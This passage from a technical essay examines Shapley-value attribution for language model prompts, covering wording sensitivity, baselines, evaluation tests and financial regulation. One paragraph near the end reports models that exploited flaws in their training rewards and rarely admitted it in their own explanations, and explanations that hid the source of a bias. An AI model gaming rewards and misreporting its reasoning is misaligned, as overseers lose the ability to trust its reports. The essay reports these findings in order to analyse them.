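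### When the fragment is no longer a question

A fragment may also leave the model with a different problem, or with nothing to answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a prompt about how long two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle, where the correct answer is one hour. Without the puzzle's size and the pair's speeds, the model could not calculate the time, but it still answered with small numbers of hours. Without the request to convert units, it usually answered 60, the time in minutes, because the problem had changed.

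A chatbot might instead ask what the customer wants. Suppose the shop's chatbot asks such clarifying questions in 70% of its responses to the empty prompt and 50% of its responses to the review alone, but never when the prompt includes the customer's needs. If the analyst counts these questions as "no recommendation", the credits are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, as before. If the analyst discards them and scores only the other responses, the credits are 0.28 and 0.18. Much of A's original credit therefore came from making the customer's request clear enough to answer. The analyst could show this directly by treating clarifying questions as a separate group of responses with its own credits.

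Researchers have tried to reduce the distortion that missing text causes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct it in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* by training a small linear layer on the outputs of the unchanged model. They tested this method on medical benchmarks, so it is unclear how well it would work for a chatbot's free text. *Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise to the input instead of removing tokens, and reports more faithful attributions on three tasks and six models.

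Choosing larger players can avoid fragments. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) applies Shapley values to a prompt that classifies film reviews. The players are whole worked examples and the baseline is the same prompt with no examples, so every coalition is a prompt that somebody could have written.

### The same question in different wordings

Some researchers use language models in place of human survey respondents. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a paper he revised in 2026, measures how much a simulated choice depends on the products and how much on the way the question is written. In his main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, Flight B costs $350 and takes two, and the model must answer with one letter. The payoff is based on the log-odds of answering A:

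$$f(x) = \log\frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt. A positive score favours Flight A, and a negative one favours Flight B. Mohammadi reads the two probabilities directly from four open models, so the scores have no sampling noise. Scores from one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, could still differ by up to 0.31 because of technical details such as how the software batched the prompts.

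Mohammadi first added characters that didn't change any information about the flights. Adding four zero-width spaces, invisible to a reader, raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding a fifth lowered it to 0.500. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi picked these cases because they were striking, but for three of the four models, adding line breaks changed the score on all sixteen versions of the flight question.

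Running the same prompt repeatedly can't reveal this dependence, because every run samples from the same distribution. After 10,000 runs of the original prompt, an analyst would know that Muse Glimmer chooses the cheaper flight about 44% of the time, give or take one percentage point. Those runs wouldn't show that the figure is 53% for a prompt that looks identical. A margin of error based on repeated runs therefore covers only the wording the analyst used.

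### Dividing credit among edits

To find out which wording choices matter, Mohammadi uses what he calls the edit game, in which the players are changes to a complete question. Ten edits affect only the presentation, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or putting both flights on one line. The eleventh changes Flight A's price by $150. The baseline is the original question, and each of the 2,048 combinations of edits produces a complete question, so missing text isn't a problem.

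The effects of the edits can be judged against the effect of the price change. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues for the reverse comparison. Before crediting an effect to a deliberate change, such as swapping a person's gender, researchers should check that harmless changes don't move the output just as much.

Ignoring signs, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions for Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of the questions. This comparison favours the edits because it compares the sum of ten credits with one. For Muse Glimmer, the median credit for the price change was 1.51, while no single edit had a median above 0.33.

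The effect of one change also depends on which other changes have been made. Raising Flight A's price lowered Muse Glimmer's score by 3.25 with the original wording but by 2.50 after all ten edits. Putting the flights on one line raised the score by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered it by 0.38 when it was the last of the ten. Its Shapley value among the ten edits was −0.08, which a reader could easily mistake for no effect.

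Mohammadi then tested a classic framing cue, the word "only" before the $200 price. In the original wording, it raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, exactly the same increase that four invisible characters had caused. He repeated the test in all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce.

| Effect of "only" on choosing the cheaper flight | Number of wordings |
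|---|---|
| Less likely | 429 |
| Unchanged | 248 |
| More likely | 347 |

A researcher who tried only the original wording would have reported that the cue works. Rounding probably explains some of the many unchanged cases, since nearly all of Muse Glimmer's scores in a related test were multiples of 1/16. For Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B, the cue's effect hardly depends on the wording. "Only" made the cheaper flight *less* likely, the opposite of the cue's purpose, in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings for the 31B model and in 994 for the 12B model.

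### Dividing credit among words

The word game divides the answer to a single question among the question's words. The flight question has 49 players, including line breaks and some punctuation marks. Each price or travel time, with its unit, is one player. An underscore replaces each missing word, and the baseline prompt has every word replaced. Mohammadi estimates the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which takes up to 50,000 prompts per question.

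He summarizes the result as the attribute share, the fraction of all credit that goes to the two prices and two travel times:

$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in N} |\phi_i|}$$

The set 𝒜 contains those four players. The absolute values stop positive and negative credits from cancelling.

| Model | Median attribute share, 16 flight questions |
|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% |
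| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% |

If all 49 players had equal credit, the share would be 8.2%. In Muse Glimmer's answer to the main example, the player with the most credit was the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer "A or B."

In ten of the sixteen questions, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other. All four models chose that flight with a probability above 0.9, so they do not mostly ignore the flights.

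Prices can have a low share even when a model interprets them correctly. Suppose a price raises the score by 2, but only if five other words are present to explain what the number means. The price is added last in one sixth of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or 0.33. Each of the other five words also gets 0.33, because the score rises only once all six are present. The price's share is therefore 17%, even though the other words only explain the price. The attribute share thus combines distortion from the wording with the ordinary contribution of words that make the attribute understandable.

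### Shapley values and single removals

Mohammadi reports each word's Shapley value alongside the effect of adding only that word to the prompt of underscores and the word's leave-one-out effect in the complete prompt. The table shows some of Muse Glimmer's results for the main example.

| Word | Shapley value | Effect alone | Effect in the complete prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
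| "5 hours" | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.44 | 0.69 | −1.13 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

In the complete prompt, the effect of "$200" is about ten times its Shapley value. This is because a Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of other words, from none to all 48. The complete prompt contributes only 1/49 of the average, and about half of the weight falls on prompts with at most 24 of the other words. A price surrounded by underscores means little, but a lone "B." strongly favours the answer B.

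The two measures can have opposite signs. For "$350", the Shapley value is too close to zero for its sign to mean much. The "A" in the instruction is a clearer case. Its Shapley value is 0.44, with a standard error of 0.04, but in the complete prompt the word makes the answer A less likely. The signs agreed for a median of 66% to 75% of the words with a measurable effect in a flight question, depending on the model.

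The same problem affects descriptions of the respondent. Adding "You are a consumer" before the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, but the sentence received only 1% of the credit.

Word credits are also a poor guide to which rewordings matter. Mohammadi compared the size of each edit's credit with the total credit of the words it changed, and the median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27 for the four models. Neither result is wrong, because the two games measure different things. An analyst who wants to know how a change would affect the finished prompt's output should test it in that prompt. The Shapley value is useful for dividing the whole difference between the baseline and the full prompt.

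### Changing the baseline and the players

Mohammadi repeated the word games for Qwen 3.8 27B with other baselines and payoff scales. The last two columns of the table compare the new credits with the original ones, which used underscores as the baseline and log-odds as the payoff scale.

| Change | Median attribute share | Credits with the same sign | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | – | – |
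| Nothing in place of missing words | 24.6% | 71% | 0.67 |
| Random tokens in their place (five versions) | 19.4% to 23.3% | 71% to 75% | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Probability instead of log-odds | 16.4% | 89% | 0.94 |
| Log probability instead of log-odds | 24.2% | 87% | 0.94 |

The median share stays between 16.4% and 24.6%, so the finding that prices and times receive a minority of the credit doesn't depend on the underscore. The credits of individual words are much less stable, and more than a quarter of them change sign with a different baseline. Some of these are probably close to zero, but a ranking of single words from only one baseline is still unreliable.

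Grouping words changes the share much more.

| Players | Number | Median attribute share |
|---|---|---|
| Every word separately | 49 | 19.1% |
| Phrases, such as "costs $200," | 10 | 40.8% |
| The four values, and everything else as one player | 5 | 64.7% |

In the example of a price that needs five other words, merging those five into one player raises the price's share from 17% to 50%, and merging all six raises it to 100%, although the model's responses are the same in each case. Merging can also lower a share. In a small invented game, Mohammadi shows one falling from 40% to 37.5%.

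The share also depends on how an attribute is defined. When he also counted context words such as "flights" and "costs", the median share with 49 players rose to 75.7%. A share of 20% or 65% therefore means little unless the reader knows how the analyst divided the prompt.

### Regression on whole components

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, vary complete pieces of text instead of words. Their question is "3+2=". Before it, they place one of seven short texts or none, and any selection of ten solved sums, five of them wrong. This makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. The score y is the probability that the next token is "5", divided by that probability for the question alone. They then fit

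$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i + e$$

where each x is 1 if a component is present and 0 if it is absent, and e is the part of the score that the components don't explain. A solved sum's coefficient β is the average difference that including it makes across all the combinations. It is therefore closer to a Banzhaf value than to a Shapley value.

The regression explained 72% of the variation in scores for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. All five wrong sums lowered both models' scores, but the instructions had less predictable effects. "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS's score by 3.06 and raised Mistral's by 0.05. One of the seven texts was a single underscore, a common placeholder. It had no clear effect on Mistral's score but lowered GPT-OSS's by 0.23, which is direct evidence that a placeholder can affect the answer.

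Lauziere and colleagues take the coefficients' high correlation with adjusted Shapley values (0.969 for Mistral and 0.997 for GPT-OSS) as validation of their method. But both measures average differences between the same scores, so they should be similar whether or not they describe any particular prompt well. (The published formula for the adjusted values also appears to invert Shapley's weights, which may be a misprint.)

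The regression's prediction can be far from a single prompt's actual score. A prompt containing only the question has a score of 1 by definition, but the fitted model predicts 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS, because one fixed contribution per component cannot capture how the components interact.

Lauziere and colleagues also fitted regressions with interactions. Two wrong sums appearing together usually did less harm than their separate effects would suggest. The best of these regressions explained 86% of the variation for Mistral and 80% for GPT-OSS. Because the experiment covered every combination and used exact probabilities, the regression's errors are mostly interactions it leaves out, not random noise. The published p-values therefore need caution.

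Regression on whole components suits an engineer choosing among instructions or examples, because each alternative is text that could go into the prompt. It can also handle sampled answers that are either right or wrong. However, it cannot show which words of an instruction matter. The experiment also used only one arithmetic problem.

### What to declare with a score

Mohammadi recommends stating the players, the baseline, the scale of the payoff and the uncertainty. Nguyen's five choices already cover the score and the parts that can receive credit, but the analyst also has to say what replaced the missing text. If a cut-down prompt can produce something other than an answer, readers need to know how the analyst scored that output.

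"The review has a credit of 0.2" is therefore incomplete. A full statement would also include the payoff, the margin of error, the review's leave-one-out effect, and whether the credit is similar with other wordings. It would specify that the two players were the customer's needs and the review, that the analyst left parts out by deleting them, and that requests for clarification counted as no recommendation.

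The analyst should settle these choices before seeing any answers. Otherwise, as Mohammadi warns, they can easily keep the wording that gives the result they hoped for, and the same is true of baselines and groupings.

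## Do the attributions pass tests and help people?

An attribution can be stable and precise but still useless. For example, a rule that gave all the credit to a prompt's longest sentence would produce the same result on every run, whatever the model did.

Whether an attribution is meaningful depends on what people want from it. They may want to predict what will happen if they change the prompt. They may expect irrelevant text to receive almost no credit, or a second run to give similar credits. Or they may need help deciding, for example, how to repair a prompt or whether to trust a response. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

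### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the parts of a prompt one at a time, from most credit to least, and records the payoff after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty prompt and adds the parts in the same order. If the credits rank the parts correctly, the payoff should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

Suppose the shop's prompt contains the customer's needs (A), the review (B) and the line with today's date (C), which has no effect. The table compares the correct ranking with its reverse, using the exact probability of a recommendation.

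| Test and order | Start | One part | Two parts | Three parts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion: C, B, A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion: A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Insertion: C, B, A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

A good result is a low average in the deletion test and a high average in the insertion test. Both tests use only the order of the credits, so their results would be the same if every credit were twice as large as it should be.

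Nguyen ran both tests on OLMoE with credits from Integrated Gradients, comparing each ranking with five random ones. The attribution ranking beat the random rankings for 91% of the answer tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. The credits often didn't add up to the change in the score, but the size of this error correlated only weakly with the test results (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22), so a ranking can still be useful when the total is wrong.

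With generated text, the analyst also has to decide whether to recompute the probability of the original response after removing a part, or have the model write a new response. Nguyen's rule is that the test should measure the same quantity as the attribution, so an analyst testing credits for a particular response should recompute that response's probability.

The two choices can lead to opposite results. In an earlier example, removing the review cut the probability of "You should buy it" from 0.4 to 0.1 but left the total probability of a recommendation at 0.8. A large attribution to the review therefore passes a test that rescores the sentence but fails one that generates new responses and counts the recommendations, because the review affected only the wording.

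New responses also vary by chance, so each step of the test needs many of them. The analyst shouldn't reuse the responses that produced the credits. Suppose the stored response with the date happened to recommend the product and the one without it didn't, so the date received credit by chance. A deletion test on the same two responses would show the same drop and seem to confirm the credit.

### FeatureSHAP and irrelevant text

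Another test is to add text that shouldn't matter and see how much credit it gets. TokenSHAP's test of this kind was inconclusive. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger one on FeatureSHAP, a method for programming tasks that builds on TokenSHAP.

FeatureSHAP uses larger players than single tokens, so a 200-token prompt might become only eight players. For writing code from a description, gpt-4.1-mini splits the description into meaningful segments without changing the text. For summarizing code, a parser splits the function into its declaration and each of its main statements.

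Like TokenSHAP, FeatureSHAP calculates credits from a similarity score. It uses CodeBLEU for code, which compares the text, syntax and data flow of two programs, and BERTScore for summaries. It then rescales the credits to total 1. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU may not detect when two differently written programs do the same thing.

They tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. They inserted a nonsense sentence into each prompt, such as a claim that zebras find their way through caves by sonar. They kept only the prompts whose output stayed exactly the same, then measured the inserted sentence's share of the credit.

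In a harder version, the inserted text came from another prompt in the same dataset. For this version, they also had GPT-5-mini read each prompt and output and estimate how important each part was. The table shows the range of average shares across the four models.

| Inserted text and task | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, writing code | 1.0–2.9% | – | 16.1–18.0% |
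| Nonsense, summarizing code | 1.7–4.9% | – | 17.3–19.4% |
| From another prompt, writing code | 0.9–2.5% | 1.4–2.8% | 14.6–17.0% |
| From another prompt, summarizing code | 1.7–3.5% | 2.2–3.1% | 16.3–19.0% |

FeatureSHAP's median share was zero in every case, and it did statistically significantly better than GPT-5-mini in six of eight comparisons. But GPT-5-mini came close without running the model it was supposed to explain. Vitale and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini can spot inserted text because the text looks out of place, so a low score on this test doesn't prove that a method has measured the model's behaviour.

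Keeping only the prompts with unchanged outputs also makes the test easier. Of 1,140 code-writing tasks, between 127 and 395 remained in the nonsense test, depending on the model, and between 54 and 210 remained in the harder test. Because of this selection, removing the inserted text from the full prompt never changes the output in the remaining tasks. The text may still affect shorter prompts, because a model that receives only a sentence about zebras might write something about zebras. A small credit for the inserted text is therefore not always an error.

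Vitale and colleagues mostly avoided varying output by using greedy decoding, though they acknowledge that this only partly removes the variation. At a higher temperature, few prompts would pass their filter, because even two responses to the same prompt are rarely identical. To adapt the test, an analyst could insert text that doesn't measurably change the distribution of responses to the full prompt, then check whether that text's credit differs from zero by more than the margin of error.

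### What the programmers thought

Vitale and colleagues also showed six FeatureSHAP explanations to 37 people from their academic network. About half were PhD students, and 19% worked in industry. Each explanation highlighted each part of the input according to its credit.

Participants rated whether the highlighted parts were the most important ones and whether the highlighting was useful. The median for both was 4 out of 5, although one code-writing example got only 3 for importance. One participant would have rewritten a prompt after seeing that the model put less emphasis on the code for matching text patterns. Another worried about accepting a program that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

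Like MExGen's survey, this one measured opinions. The participants had no way to check what had influenced the model, so their ratings show only that the explanations were plausible. The survey also had no comparison group working without highlights. To find out whether the highlights help, researchers could count how many faulty programs people catch with and without them.

### Predicting the model's next answer

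An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do, regardless of how convincing it seems. Hong and Roth (2026) ran such a test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, with language models in place of human readers.

The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. A small model answered both, and GPT-5-mini, the judge, tried to predict the small model's answer to the second. The judge saw the small model's answer to the first question, either alone or with an explanation of that answer.

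Some of the explanations came from MExGen's local Shapley values. They named the sentence or word with the most credit, using either a fixed template or a more fluent sentence written by a language model. Others came from the model itself, which either justified its answer afterwards or reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

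| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the most credit | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Word with the most credit | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent version | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Explanations made up of single words did not help. One only identified "Arthur" as the most important token, which is little use for predicting how the model would answer another question. Making the explanation more fluent didn't help much either.

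The gain from whole sentences is harder to interpret because the judge prompts that Hong and Roth published contain the two questions but not the passage. A quoted sentence could therefore help the judge work out the second answer without revealing anything about the model. For Llama, quoting a random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points. The sentences MExGen selected added about 12 more, but they may simply have contained more information relevant to the second question.

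The same doubt applies to the step-by-step reasoning. When the judge predicted Llama's answers, Llama's own reasoning added 24.0 points, but Qwen's added 22.8 and Mistral's 19.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage that any of these models could supply.

The results for attributions were also less robust. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, Llama's reasoning still added 17.9 points, but the sentence with the most credit added only 3.9. Hong and Roth then trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with or without learning from the explanations. Template explanations changed the smaller model's accuracy by at most one percentage point, while Llama's reasoning improved it by 15.3 points and Mistral's by 3.3.

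The study didn't involve human readers, so it can't show how much the explanations would help people. It also asked for a single answer to each question. If a model's answers vary, the reader should instead predict how often it will give each answer. Suppose a reader knows that the shop's chatbot recommends the product 80% of the time and that the review has a credit of 0.2. They might expect it to recommend the product 60% of the time without the review, but the true rate is 50%.

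### The same credits, different behaviour

The credit of 0.2 is exact, so sampling noise didn't cause that wrong prediction. It was wrong because Shapley values don't contain enough information to predict the effect of removing one part. The table shows three chatbots with the same credits, 0.5 for the customer's needs (A) and 0.2 for the review (B).

| Chatbot | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Effect of removing the review |
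|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Falls by 0.3 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | No change |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Rises by 0.1 |

Someone who sees only the credits can't tell which chatbot they have, so they can't know whether removing the review would lower the chance of a recommendation, raise it or leave it unchanged.

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models.

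Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income alone, and the baseline is an income of $20,000. The score is 0.3 at the baseline and 0.7 for an applicant who earns $40,000, so SHAP credits income with 0.4. This credit doesn't depend on the score at $45,000, so it would be the same whether earning $5,000 more raised the applicant's score to 0.8 or lowered it to 0.6. Averaging over many baseline incomes doesn't fix this, because a flexible model can offset a change in the score at one income with a change at another.

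An analyst who has only the credit must treat the two models alike. If they say that a raise would help with probability p, they are right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. For any rule based on the credits,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the chance of reporting no effect when there is none. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. The two also add up to 1 for a coin toss, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to include pairs like the two in the example, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

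The theorem applies to models that always return the same number for the same input, so it is as much a problem for SHAP on an ordinary credit model as on a chatbot. It assumes inputs that can vary continuously, such as income, so it doesn't directly cover removing whole sentences. The three chatbots show that a similar problem exists there.

Nguyen notes that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because its credits don't sum to the required total on that model. The theorem does cover SHAP, but it describes the worst case among many possible models. SHAP may still predict a particular model's behaviour well, but only experiments can show whether it does.

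Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. The bank can enter a higher income to see whether it would help an applicant. The shop can generate 100 responses with the review and 100 without it to measure the review's effect. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.5, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.06, so the shop will almost certainly detect the effect. This test is more reliable than SHAP and usually takes less computation, but the analyst has to know which change to test.

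### What financial regulators require

The law often requires lenders to explain their decisions. Guo and colleagues examine six regulatory frameworks and argue that no current method can meet these requirements for language models. The frameworks include the EU's AI Act and others from the United States, Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bank for International Settlements. They say the US requirement to explain unfavourable decisions covers more than $5 trillion of consumer credit.

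Only one of their main arguments is about SHAP, and it concerns how much computation an exact calculation takes when every token is a player. A lender can avoid that computation by using the fields of a loan application as players or by sampling coalitions.

They also report that LIME's rankings change when it explains the same input again. LIME perturbs the input at random, so this can happen even if the model always gives the same answer.

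Explanations that models write themselves can omit what influenced the output. In controlled experiments, only 1 of 426 biased outputs mentioned the feature behind the bias. When models had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards, their explanations mentioned this less than 2% of the time. These omissions are a reason to prefer methods that measure behaviour, as SHAP does. They also limit what we can conclude from Hong and Roth's experiment, because reasoning that helps a reader predict ordinary answers can still leave out a bias.

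None of these arguments shows that SHAP is meaningless when responses vary. The theorem is a more serious problem for lenders, because a rejected applicant may want to know what would change the decision, and SHAP can't be used to find that out reliably. If the model's decisions also vary between runs, credits for the approval rate explain an individual decision only if the lender bases it on that rate instead of on one sampled answer.

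Guo and colleagues consider several counterarguments, including hybrid systems and rules that regulate outcomes instead of explanations, but they still call for fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on where firms can use language models.

Financial firms already use methods that explain a model's decision after the model has made it. The CFA Institute, a professional body for the investment industry, describes their use in risk assessment, investment decisions and regulatory compliance. Using these methods doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, and the institute recommends global standards for measuring their quality.

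Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals, including regulators, for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*. They argue that a firm's choice of model depends on regulatory limits, tight budgets and demands for speed, as well as on the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A lender that has to answer within seconds can't wait for thousands of sampled responses, though it could compute the credits afterwards for applicants who ask for an explanation.
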